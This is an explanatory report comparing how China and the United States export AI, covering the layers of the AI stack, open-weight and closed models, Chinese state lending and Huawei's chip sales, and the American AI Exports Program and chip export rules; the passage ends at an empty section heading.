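# China's AI and Global Interests: How Chinese, American and Other AI Exports Compare

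## What counts as an AI export, and how can its effects be judged?

China and the United States are the two largest developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and firms in both countries supply it to the rest of the world. They supply physical products such as processors and data centres, services that customers use over the internet, and files that anyone can download for free. All of these count as AI exports when the user is in another country, whether the supplier sold them, a state bank lent the money for them or the developer gave them away. DevelopmentAid's *Artificial intelligence could transform world trade with right policies, report* cites a World Trade Organization estimate that trade in goods that make AI possible, including semiconductors and raw materials, came to $2.3 trillion in 2023, though many of those goods have other uses too. Governments and researchers disagree sharply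 about whether China's part in this trade is good for the world.

### The AI stack

An AI service needs several layers of technology, together called the AI stack. When a nurse types a question into a hospital's app, the app sends the text to a model, a very large mathematical function whose settings (called parameters or weights) come from training on huge amounts of text. The model runs on chips that a cloud company rents out, in a data centre that may be in another country. Standards allow the parts to work together. Chinese and American firms compete at every layer.

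| Layer | What it does | A Chinese example | An American example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Supply the processing power, or compute, that trains and runs models | Huawei's Ascend processors | Nvidia's Blackwell processors |
| Data centres | House, power, cool and connect the chips | The national data centre that Senegal opened in 2021 with Huawei equipment | The data centres that Microsoft opened in South Africa in 2019 |
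| Cloud services | Rent out compute and storage over the internet | Alibaba Cloud | Amazon Web Services |
| Models | Turn a question, image or recording into an answer | Alibaba's Qwen | OpenAI's GPT |
| Applications | Put a model to a particular use | DeepSeek's chatbot | Microsoft's Copilot |
| Standards | Let parts from different makers work together | CANN, Huawei's software for programming its chips | CUDA, Nvidia's equivalent |

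A buyer's existing software can tie the buyer to one chip maker, even though no committee adopted Nvidia's CUDA or Huawei's CANN as a formal standard. For example, a program written for CUDA needs reworking before it runs on Huawei's chips.

Lists of the stack's layers differ. In *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake*, Huang (2026), the chief executive of Nvidia, counts energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications, and argues that every successful application creates demand for all the layers below it, down to the power plant. Nvidia has a commercial interest in that view because it sells chips, but Huang is right about energy, since a country without reliable electricity cannot host much of the stack. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), left out energy and added data pipelines, labelling systems and security measures. *Don't Overthink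 "The AI Stack"*, from the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, reported "a great deal of confusion" about the term inside and outside government. The Commerce Department asked companies whether its definition needed clarifying.

A finished product often combines technology from more than one country as well. In *An Open Door*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted twenty-two models that Chinese laboratories had developed on their own in 2025, only two of which were trained on Chinese chips.

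### Open-weight and closed models

A model's weights are stored in a file, which the developer can keep private or publish. That choice determines much of what a foreign user can do with the model.

OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude are closed models. The developer keeps the weights on servers it controls or authorises, and users send requests over the internet, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The developer decides how far customers may adapt the model. It can also raise the price, retire a version or cut a customer off, and its government may be able to order it to do so.

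The user of an open-weight model downloads the file, runs it on machines they choose, and can train it further to produce a derivative model. Nobody can remotely switch off a copy on a disconnected server. But the developer can stop publishing new versions, and the user still needs chips, which someone else may refuse to sell.

Munga (2026) notes in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that leading American laboratories usually keep their models closed, while open-weight models are more common among Chinese laboratories. But Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models, and Alibaba has not released the weights of some of its strongest models, including Qwen3-Max (2025).

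Even when a model's weights are public, the privacy of users' data depends on where the model runs. When DeepSeek (2025), a Chinese company, announced its R1 model, it published the weights under the MIT License, which lets anyone modify and sell the model. It also opened its own website and API the same day. A clinic that downloads R1 can keep patient data on site, but if it uses DeepSeek's website, the data goes to DeepSeek, just as data entered into ChatGPT goes to OpenAI.

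Developers can publish a model's weights without publishing its training data. DeepSeek did this with R1, so users can alter the model but cannot inspect the data it was trained on. According to the *DeepSeek R1* entry in the OSAI Index, a catalogue that rates how open models are, DeepSeek has disclosed only that the first stage of training used 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in Chinese and English. Munga writes that users can run an open-weight model "with its full training data", which is wrong for R1 and for most other open-weight models. Ai2, an American research institute, discloses more about its OLMo models, publishing the source code and information about the training data so that others can study how it built them.

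### Turning points, 2015 to 2026

The Chinese government launched the Digital Silk Road in 2015 as the digital part of its Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of infrastructure abroad, and Chinese firms then built networks and data centres across Asia, Africa and Latin America. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which was free to anyone and which CSIS judged to be on a par with the most advanced American models of 2024. That same month the Biden administration proposed worldwide rules on access to advanced chips. President Trump dropped them in May, and on 23 July 2025 he published an AI Action Plan under which the United States would export its whole AI stack to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) described this as a shift from a policy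 based mainly on restriction to active promotion. On 29 September 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump issued an order replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the executive branch. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the new term uses the existing legal definition of AI, so it covers the same technologies as before. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Federal agencies still mix the two terms, and California's governor has told state agencies to keep the old one.

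### Whose interests count

Trump's export order calls for American technology, standards and governance models to spread worldwide, partly to "secure our continued technological dominance". Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) concluded that Washington saw the rest of the world as a market and meant to tie its partners into ecosystems they would depend on. The Atlantic Council's *Navigating the US-PRC tech competition in the Global South* argues that China needs foreign markets because its high-tech factories produce far more than Chinese buyers want, and that Beijing also hopes to weaken American influence and isolate Taiwan. The Atlantic Council is an American think tank that writes with American interests in view, which may affect its account of Chinese motives.

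The exporting state has a stake in the outcome, and so does the recipient country, where the government and the public may want different things. A police chief may welcome a camera network that journalists in the same city have good reason to fear, and a minister can sign for a loan that taxpayers will still be repaying long after the next election. Other countries can be affected too. CSIS warns that American export controls aimed at China could also leave developing countries short of the technology they need to build their own systems. It also cites Chinese work on a potential military tool based on Llama, a model that the American company Meta had released for anyone to download. People in neighbouring countries may be affected by the results, though they had no say in Meta's decision.

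The world's interests cannot mean the exporting state's interests alone. China and the United States together hold only about a fifth of the world's population. Their governments also define success partly as the other's failure, so if national interests were the standard, the same sale would count as a global gain in Beijing and a global loss in Washington. An export can benefit both the exporter and the customer, as most trade does, but an outsider cannot infer from the exporter's gain how the other parties fared.

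### Six tests

The same six questions can be put to any supplier.

- Price and access: what does the user pay over the life of the system, counting electricity, staff and interest on loans, and who cannot get it at all?
- Quality and safety: does it work in the recipient's languages and conditions, and how well does it stand up to errors, attack and misuse?
- Control over data and service: where do the data sit, who can read them, and who can change or stop the service? Governments that speak of "sovereign AI" usually have this in mind.
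- Effects on rights: can people say, read and do more or less than before without a state or a company watching them?
- Ability to change supplier: how much time and money would a move to a competitor take? Where the cost is so high that a user stays put despite a better offer, economists speak of lock-in.
- Effects on third countries: who gains or loses without having been a party to the deal?

The answers can vary as much by layer as by exporter. In Uganda, Munga reports, the developer of the Sunflower language model built it on Alibaba's Qwen 3, then used Google's Gemma for newer work. Gemma's smaller models cost about the same to train, needed less compute to run, could fit on a phone and could handle speech, which matters where many people cannot read. The developer therefore switched from a Chinese supplier to an American one for practical reasons. The Atlantic Council points out that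 Chinese firms often sell networks, data centres and software as one package, which makes it harder for the buying country to switch later. An American package that covered as many layers would deserve the same suspicion.

The results can't be added up because they have no common unit. A poor country may reasonably accept more dependence in return for a lower price, and outsiders are badly placed to say how much dependence is too much. The recipient's government is also a poor judge of the effects on rights, since it may be the one carrying out the surveillance.

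### Three errors in comparison

A fair comparison of Chinese and American AI exports stays within one layer or covers the whole stack on both sides. Comparing American chips with free Chinese models makes China look generous and the United States grasping, because the chips are expensive and some destinations need a licence from Washington to buy them, while anyone can download Qwen for free. That contrast leaves out that Huawei charges for its processors and Google gives Gemma away. Exports in one layer can also raise demand in another, so a free Chinese model can lead to sales for Nvidia. Huang says that R1 increased demand for chips and energy by making a strong model widely available.

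Another mistake is to ignore what would have happened without the export. The Atlantic Council cites reports that Chinese firms charge 30 to 40 percent less than European and American competitors for networks and related services. It also finds that many countries see few alternatives to Chinese suppliers. Suppose a Western firm would charge $100 million for a network and a Chinese firm $65 million. A government that would otherwise have bought the Western network gains $35 million, adjusted for any difference in quality. A government that would otherwise have bought nothing gains the network's full value to the country, minus $65 million. The same reasoning applies to harm. If a police force would have bought equivalent cameras from a French or Japanese company, the Chinese sale adds little to surveillance in that city. If nobody else would have supplied or financed the cameras, the sale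 accounts for all the surveillance they make possible.

People also tend to judge one exporter by its intentions and the other by its results. An American official can describe a Chinese data centre in terms of Beijing's ambitions and an American one in terms of the hospitals it serves. A Chinese official can quote the word "dominance" from Trump's order and then point to millions of free downloads. Chatham House published its criticism in the same month as the Action Plan, before the plan could have had measurable effects, so its article is evidence about aims. The title of the UN plan that China co-sponsored in 2024, the *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All*, is also evidence about aims. Aims help in guessing how a supplier might behave in a crisis, but they are a poor guide to what a clinic has received.

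### A ministry's choice

Suppose a health ministry wants an AI assistant for nurses in rural clinics. It could use a company's closed model, hosted abroad, for one cent a question, or download an open-weight model for free and spend $300,000 a year on servers, electricity and engineers. The two options cost the same at 30 million questions a year. At 10 million, the hosted model costs $100,000, a third as much as the downloaded one. At 60 million, the hosted model costs $600,000, twice as much as the downloaded one, provided the ministry's servers can handle the load.

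The hosted model gives better answers at first, but the ministry's engineers can train the open-weight model on the local language and the national treatment guidelines, and within a year the nurses may prefer it. The engineers must also find the model's faults and defend it against attackers, work that the company does for its hosted customers. Patient records are a harder problem. The Trump administration acknowledged in its Action Plan, as reproduced by AGORA, that many governments hold sensitive data they cannot send to the vendors of closed models. Keeping the records in the country protects patients from a foreign company and its government, but not from their own interior ministry, which could demand both the records and the model with no outside firm in a position to refuse.

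Both kinds of customer can change supplier. A customer of the hosted service can switch its app to a competitor within weeks, unless the app relies on features that only one company offers. A ministry with its own servers can load a different model, but has to repeat the training. If the ministry publishes its derivative model, clinics across the border that work in the same language can use it for free, and so can anyone who wants to remove the safeguards.

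A law against sending patient records abroad could rule out the hosted model. Without such a law, a ministry with few engineers and light use would probably do better to rent, and one with good engineers and heavy use to download. These considerations apply whichever of the two models is Chinese.

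## How does China export AI?

Chinese AI reaches users abroad through five main channels. The table shows who pays for each, at the start and later.

| Channel | Who pays at the start | Who pays later |
|---|---|---|
| Networks and data centres | A Chinese state bank, through a loan | The recipient country's taxpayers, with interest |
| Cloud services | The Chinese cloud company, which equips the data centres | Customers, according to use |
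| Training programmes | Mostly the Chinese government | Nobody directly |
| Paid model services | The developer, which trains and runs the model | Customers, according to use |
| Open-weight models | The developer, which trains the model | Users, for their own computers, with nothing going to the developer |

### Loans for networks

The Digital Silk Road mostly exported the infrastructure AI runs on, such as telephone networks, undersea cables and data centres. Typically, a government that wanted a network borrowed from a Chinese state bank, such as the Export-Import Bank of China, often on easier terms than a commercial lender would give. The contract often required the borrower to spend the money with particular Chinese firms. A contractor such as Huawei then built the network. Much of the money therefore passed from one Chinese organisation to another, but the borrower still owed the debt.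 The bank took the risk of default, and the contractor gained a customer that would need repairs and upgrades for years.

The Atlantic Council measured this lending using records from AidData, an American research group. It counted more than 750 projects worth over $1 million each in 122 countries between 2000 and 2021. Together they received more than $70 billion in loans, investments and grants, or about $93 million per project. Many of them began before Beijing launched the Digital Silk Road in 2015, and the count includes ordinary telephone networks. New commitments averaged $4 billion a year from 2006 to 2020 and then tapered off. The figures stop in 2021, so they don't show whether lending has since recovered.

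The networks that Chinese firms have already built abroad may help them sell AI, because the company that built a country's data centre is well placed to add AI services to it. In a dataset covering fifteen large Chinese technology companies, the Atlantic Council found that Huawei and ZTE, the two main makers of telecoms equipment, accounted for nearly 40 percent of AI-related projects in Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. This is consistent with the argument but does not prove it, because the two firms could have won the AI work on price.

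### Cloud services and training

Cloud companies sell abroad through regions, which are groups of data centres that each serve one part of the world. The company pays for the servers and recovers the money through usage fees, so it needs many local customers. *Assessing US-China tech competition in the Global South* (Dohmen, 2024) describes Alibaba's expansion in Mexico, Malaysia, Thailand and the Philippines as a way to win customers for its AI products, and notes that Microsoft, Amazon and Google do the same.

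According to the Atlantic Council, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei together receive less than a tenth of the world's cloud spending, while the three largest American companies receive close to two thirds. The Chinese companies' share includes sales in China, so their share elsewhere is presumably smaller.

Chinese technology giants have signed dozens of agreements in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates since 2018, but the largest with a published value is a $206 million joint venture by SenseTime, a facial recognition company. *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) concludes that China's technology business in the Gulf is broad but shallow. Lee writes for Alhurra, an outlet that the US government founded. Many of the contracts are secret, so their total value could be higher than the published figures suggest.

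China also offers training, which is cheaper to provide. Under the 2024 AI Capacity-Building Action Plan, China's foreign ministry offered developing countries technical expertise, open-weight models and infrastructure. In September 2026, President Xi Jinping proposed an open-source AI community, including technical training, to the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to CKGSB Knowledge's *China’s AI push to the Global South* (2026). Training can lead to sales years later, because engineers tend to recommend the tools they learned on.

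### What the developers earn abroad

Chinese developers also charge foreign users for access to models on their own servers. Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens for Qwen4-Max, its flagship of November 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). A 2,000-token question with a 500-token answer costs about half a cent, so Alibaba would have to sell about 190 billion such exchanges to take in $1 billion.

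Nobody outside the companies seems to know how much of this business comes from abroad. Cynthia Zhang, an AI venture capitalist, said in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026) that Chinese developers' sales were growing rapidly but were unlikely to match those of OpenAI or Anthropic in the near term. Yicai published no revenue figure for any Chinese developer. Zhang's only figure was for Fireworks AI, a California company that runs Chinese open-weight models for large firms and has passed $1 billion in annualised revenue. Fireworks also runs other models, so only part of that revenue comes from Chinese ones, and it owes their developers nothing if the licence is as permissive as the one for DeepSeek's R1.

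The Atlantic Council compared the 2019 and 2023 annual reports of the equipment makers Huawei and ZTE and found that both firms earned a smaller share of their revenue outside China in 2023. American sanctions and the pandemic hit both firms during those years, so the decline is weak evidence about how well they would do without state loans.

### Why a company gives its weights away

Training a model costs the same whether or not the developer publishes it, and an extra copy costs almost nothing. The developer has to decide whether it will gain more from free copies than it loses in fees.

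A Chinese developer that wants a Brazilian bank to use its model could host the model itself or publish the weights. To host it, the developer would need servers near Brazil with advanced chips, and the bank would have to be willing to send its customers' data to a Chinese company. Gu Zhaoqin, a lawyer in Shanghai, told Yicai Global that data compliance had become a major obstacle to Chinese AI abroad. If the developer publishes the weights, the bank can run the model on its own machines or on those of an American cloud company it already trusts, and the developer doesn't have to build anything in Brazil.

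Engineers outside the company then help improve the model. They report faults, suggest changes and find uses that the developer had not thought of. They also pay for the computing themselves, which matters to a company short of chips. As they get used to the model, they become more likely to try its successor. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, and Genspark, which makes AI agents, are both developing their own models from Chinese ones, according to Zhang.

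Some of these users will later want something they can't get for free, such as a stronger model or servers that someone else runs. Alibaba can sell them both through its cloud business. This is the weakest part of the plan, because Fireworks or Amazon can host the same free model and keep the fee. The plan suits Alibaba better than DeepSeek or Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, because neither has a cloud business of that size.

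Publishing a model also brings prestige at home, because anyone can test it and a good one quickly earns its maker a reputation among engineers, investors and officials. Moonshot unveiled its open-weight Kimi K3 on the opening day of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Lim and Wen (2026) report in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* that Xi opened the same conference and pledged China's commitment to open-source models.

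### Alibaba keeps its best model

When Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026, it returned to its earlier practice of withholding the weights of its largest model. Stan contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, but Alibaba had also kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025. Its first Max model with public weights was Qwen3.8-Max, in August 2026, according to a post on a Korean developers' forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Alibaba still plans to publish the smaller Qwen4 models.

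Money probably explains much of this. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, which would fill 2.4 terabytes of memory even at one byte each, far more than a single AI chip holds. Few clinics or universities could run such a model, but a hosting company could, and would then compete with Alibaba for the same customers. Alibaba has less to lose with a small model, since many users will run it on their own machines and would never have paid for hosting. Fear of misuse may also have played a part. A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and Alibaba stressed at the launch that it had removed training data that would make the model better at cyberattacks.

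If other Chinese developers follow Alibaba, foreign users will still get free models, but the free ones will lag behind the ones for sale.

### How far does the state direct all this?

*China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) argues that Beijing has deliberately made computing cheap so that Chinese companies can afford to give models away. The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) puts the central government in charge of where data centres go. A national computing network, still under construction, lets companies use spare capacity in existing centres. Since 2022, another programme has moved heavy computing to western provinces, where electricity is cheaper. Osaji adds that the 2025 AI Plus policy, which promotes the use of AI across the Chinese economy, favours open-weight models and international cooperation.

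These measures probably lower costs, but they are poor evidence of an export plan. By Osaji's own account, the central government took control of siting because local governments were racing to build data centres without checking demand or power supply, a problem it would have had even without foreign users of Qwen. Osaji also cites the principle of openness in China's 2017 AI plan, which is older than any of the large language models now on offer. Lim and Wen are more cautious, writing that Chinese openness fits Xi's message but is "not necessarily by geopolitical design".

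Policy and profit pulled in different directions when Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, four months after Xi's pledge in Shanghai and two months after his proposal to the BRICS countries. That would be a strange choice if Beijing decided which weights companies publish, so Alibaba seems to have made it for itself. The government can still block releases, because the Cyberspace Administration of China evaluates models before companies may publish them, but that doesn't mean it can order them. The Atlantic Council also reports that Alibaba worked with officials on how to expand its cloud business abroad.

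The state has much more say where it provides the money. A state bank that lends on condition that the borrower buys from Chinese firms is plainly directing exports. The state's role in chip exports is harder to judge. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) describes Huawei as the leader of a "Beijing-backed campaign" to export Chinese technology. Huawei can't make enough chips for its customers in China, and it recently raised the price of one of its best, the Ascend 950DT, by 60 percent. If it cared only about this year's profit, it would have little reason to look for buyers in Egypt. Huawei may be doing what Beijing wants, or it may want a foothold abroad before more countries commit to Nvidia.

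### The shortage of chips

American export controls keep Nvidia's best processors out of China, apart from modest quantities that smugglers bring in, and restrict the foreign tools that Huawei would need to make equivalents. They also cut Chinese chipmakers off from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron's latest high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data quickly to AI processors. Huawei designed its own memory for the Ascend 950 chips. In late November 2026 it was preparing to release details of a new memory chip that could outperform Samsung's and SK Hynix's current products, according to The Star's *Huawei teases next-gen AI memory chip to take on Samsung, Hynix* (2026). Huawei has given few details of its memory production, so foreign buyers have little basis for judging how many of these chips it can make.

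There is no reliable public total for Ascend output, so the evidence is indirect:

- DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times. Huawei must therefore expect to produce them in large numbers.
- In June 2026 the head of Huawei's Latin American cloud business said that the Ascend 950 family was still in the early stages of deployment in China, as Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, reports.
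- Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, says that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Xu was relying on Huawei's own data, and Nvidia can't freely sell its best chips there.

Output is probably growing, but demand in China absorbs it. Huawei plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), and it intends to double computing power with each generation.

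China has barely begun to export AI chips. By late August 2026, Huawei had spent more than a year trying to sell its Ascend chips abroad without completing a deal (Stan, 2026, *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*). In 2025 it offered buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia a couple of thousand of its second-best chips, because it could not make enough of the best. In 2026 it offered Egypt 2,008 chips, most of them from its newest line. These chips were better, but the whole order would match only a few hundred of Nvidia's top processors, and DeepSeek's planned data centre would use about eighty times as many Ascends. Soon afterwards, Egypt announced a large data centre with Nvidia technology.

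In September, Malaysia was considering the older Ascend 910C for its national AI project but had not signed an agreement, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026). Buyers there face legal as well as technical risks because the Trump administration warned in 2025 that using the 910C anywhere could violate American export rules. Huawei is also studying whether to use Ascend chips in its Latin American cloud but has no timetable.

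### What China can offer as a complete stack

Chinese firms can supply every layer of the AI stack on a small scale. Huawei can build the network and the data centre, and DeepSeek already runs its latest models on Huawei's Ascend chips. A couple of thousand of those chips might well be enough for a government that wants to run an existing model for its own ministries. Chinese chips do less work than American ones for the same power, so the electricity bill would be higher, and the Atlantic Council warns that this makes them expensive to run where energy prices are high. Huawei compensates for the weakness of each chip by linking many into clusters, soon of up to 100,000, but this is of little benefit to a buyer with only 2,000.

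China can't yet supply other countries with the hardware to train the most advanced models. Its leading laboratories still train mostly on Nvidia chips and use Chinese chips mainly to run finished models. China also has too few chips to spare for large data centres abroad. Many foreign users will therefore run Chinese models on American chips, and a government that chooses Qwen to avoid depending on the United States may still need US permission to buy the processors.

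## How does the United States export AI?

American companies sell AI abroad mostly as ordinary business. Microsoft opened its South African data centres six years before the US government had a programme for exporting AI. But the government now promotes American AI to countries that might otherwise buy from China, and restricts sales that might strengthen China.

The Commerce Department both promotes and restricts AI exports. Its International Trade Administration helps American firms sell abroad, and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which technology needs an export licence. In mid-November 2026, the Trade Administration named 33 packages of AI technology that American diplomats would offer to foreign buyers. Within about a day of that, BIS announced that buyers in five more countries would need a licence for advanced American chips.

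The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) commits the United States to promoting American technology "for legitimate commercial purposes" and to stopping others from exploiting it in ways that threaten national security. These aims conflict when the same country is both a potential customer and a security concern. Washington wants Malaysia as a market, for example, but also sees it as a route by which chips might reach China.

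### From the order to the first packages

President Trump signed Executive Order 14320 on 23 July 2025, giving the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the American AI Exports Program. The department announced the program on 21 October, the deadline. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, a law firm's summary, lists the program's goals as advancing American leadership in AI and making other countries less dependent on technology from foreign adversaries. Companies could not apply until April 2026. In March, Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the rollout as delayed and "sometimes marred by confusion".

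On 1 April 2026 the department invited companies to form consortia, each offering a complete set of AI technology. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), a package had to contain five layers:

- hardware designed for AI, such as chips and servers
- data pipelines and labelling systems, which prepare data so that a model can use it
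- AI models and systems
- security measures to protect the models
- applications for a particular industry or task

Each consortium also had to name its target markets, explain its business model, list the federal help it wanted and say how the package would advance American interests.

The programme requires packages to integrate American technology across the whole chain, from computing hardware to applications. Trump's order also requires applicants to describe how much of their hardware, if any, comes from American factories, but it doesn't set a minimum share. A high minimum would be hard to meet because the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's processors, most of them in Taiwan.

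The Commerce Department had received 78 applications when the window closed on 30 June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Officials checked that each was complete and consulted the Departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. The commerce secretary made the final choice. On 16 November the department announced the first 33 packages. By then, the programme's title used "SI" instead of "AI".

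Nineteen companies lead the 33 consortia, several of them more than one. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026) names Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake and the security company Palo Alto Networks among the leaders. Salesforce, which sells business software, leads another. Its package runs on its own cloud system, which uses infrastructure in the United States, as Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’*. Salesforce's subsidiary Informatica manages the data, and customers can build AI agents on Salesforce's models or other companies' models. A foreign ministry that bought this package would get a working service without building a data centre, but much of the system would remain under American control.

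A second route opened on 30 November for consortia that are already considering a particular foreign deal. They need to supply only the layers that the deal requires. For example, if a Peruvian bank wants software to protect a model it already runs, an American security company can apply for help with that sale without finding partners to supply chips.

### What selection is worth

A selected consortium gets access to government support but still has to find customers. American commercial diplomats show foreign governments and companies a "menu" of the selected packages. The US government can also advocate for a consortium in talks with another government, review its chip licence applications sooner and refer it to federal lenders.

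None of this guarantees approval or money. In April the department wrote that a package "may receive one or more" of the benefits, and its July statement used "may include". By November the financial benefit was a priority referral to an agency that still has to decide whether the project is sound.

Just Security's *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* names three agencies that could provide finance or reduce risk: the Export-Import Bank, the International Development Finance Corporation and the Trade and Development Agency. Their tools include loan guarantees and political risk insurance. With a guarantee, a commercial bank lends to the buyer, and the US government covers the bank's loss if the buyer defaults. Because the bank takes less risk, it can charge less interest. On a $100 million loan, cutting the rate from 10 to 7 percent would save the buyer $3 million in the first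 year, minus the guarantee fee. Political risk insurance compensates an investor if, for example, a new government seizes the data centre.

A Chinese state bank's loan often comes with a Chinese contractor, so the buyer negotiates the technology and the financing together. A selected American consortium offers a product but can only introduce the buyer to a lender. American export finance also comes with conditions, because the Export-Import Bank exists to support American sales. But a poor country that can't borrow on commercial terms may find the Chinese offer quicker and more certain, even if the American product is better.

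The Commerce Department is also setting up a centre to serve as a single point of contact. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes it as the primary national gateway for exporting American AI.

### Would the deals have happened anyway?

Just Security published an article criticising the programme shortly before the first bids were due. The article accepts the programme's strategy but argues that the programme won't do much to achieve its aim. Chinese firms are moving quickly into Southeast Asia and Latin America, and the article warns that Chinese technology could become embedded in developing countries' critical systems, as it did with 5G mobile networks.

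The April call named no priority countries. Companies had to choose their own markets and explain how selling there would serve the national interest, a phrase the call did not define. It described in fewer than 70 words the four factors officials would use to judge applications. With so little guidance, companies will tend to propose the markets where they expect to make the most money, which may not be those where a Chinese competitor is about to win.

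Foreign governments had little say in the packages either, because companies assembled them before any particular buyer had asked for one. The article argues that a government seeking sovereign AI may be reluctant to accept a package that carries the US government's name. US technology can be controversial even without that label. France hosted its national health data platform on Microsoft's cloud, faced years of controversy over whether the US government could access the data, and eventually switched to a French supplier.

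The article's most serious criticism is that the programme may be credited with sales that American firms would have made without it. The first project officials marketed under it was an AI data centre in South Korea, a rich ally where American technology companies already do business. If the data centre would have been built anyway, the programme gave South Korea little and took nothing away from China. Similarly, Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so its future foreign sales will not by themselves show that the programme works. It would be better evidence if Salesforce won a contract in a country where licensing, financing or a hesitant government had previously held it back.

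Officials defend the programme partly as serving the national interest. *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) quotes William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, as saying that American leadership in AI depends on exporting it to allies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has described the product as a "trusted, sovereign AI stack". The word "sovereign" somewhat overstates the buyer's independence, because the suppliers are in another country and subject to its export laws. A buyer that runs the system on its own premises would still have more control than one that rents it.

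The programme's design provides a better defence. Buyers can take a single layer of a full-stack package from the menu and get the rest elsewhere. A government with few engineers may prefer a complete system, because it would struggle to choose and connect the parts itself. The route that opened on 30 November starts from an actual deal, which gives the foreign customer more influence over what the consortium offers. Just Security had urged the department to put more weight on this route.

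The critics also acknowledge that deals that depend on government support often have no sound business case. If officials support them anyway, a recipient country may end up with an expensive data centre that nobody uses. However the programme is designed, avoiding such projects may mean supporting some deals that would have happened anyway. Just Security proposes asking each applicant what obstacle is blocking its deal and how federal help would remove it. That seems sensible, and it would add little more than a page to each application. By early December, the selected consortia had had less than three weeks to find customers, so it is too soon to say how many sales the programme will add.

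### Pax Silica

The State Department runs a separate effort, Pax Silica, to secure the materials and components that AI depends on. In August 2026 it started a programme to speed up trade in these goods with American allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). The United States and nine partners have since signed a declaration in San Francisco on the security of AI supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports plans for a $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, but questions who will pay for them and monitor the results. The fund is small beside China's past lending for digital infrastructure, since $250 million would cover fewer than three Digital Silk Road projects of average size. Unlike that lending, Pax Silica is mainly meant to keep supplies moving among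 countries that already cooperate, so a country outside the group may gain little from it, except perhaps lower prices if chips become less scarce.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had tried to manage the spread of AI with one set of rules for the whole world. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, it published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, with several exceptions, and new controls on the weights of closed models (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). Companies that wanted general permission to supply chips to their data centres abroad would have had to meet security standards.

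The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few limits. China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained largely shut out. Everyone else, including India, Brazil and most of Africa, could import only a limited amount of computing power unless the buyer or its government obtained special approval.

Supporters saw this as a way to stop China from obtaining chips through countries with weak controls, and to keep the most powerful data centres in places Washington trusted. But the rule would have limited how much American AI hardware most of the world could buy, just as China was offering an alternative. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. BIS never enforced the rule, but its text remained in the regulations for another eighteen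 months.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the Diffusion Rule would have stymied the global AI ecosystem and was not "worth replacing", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. He also said his bureau would take further action on chips, which it did in November in the document that formally removed the rule. Controls on models also remain possible without the rule. In June 2026, Commerce used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

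### Chips that China rents

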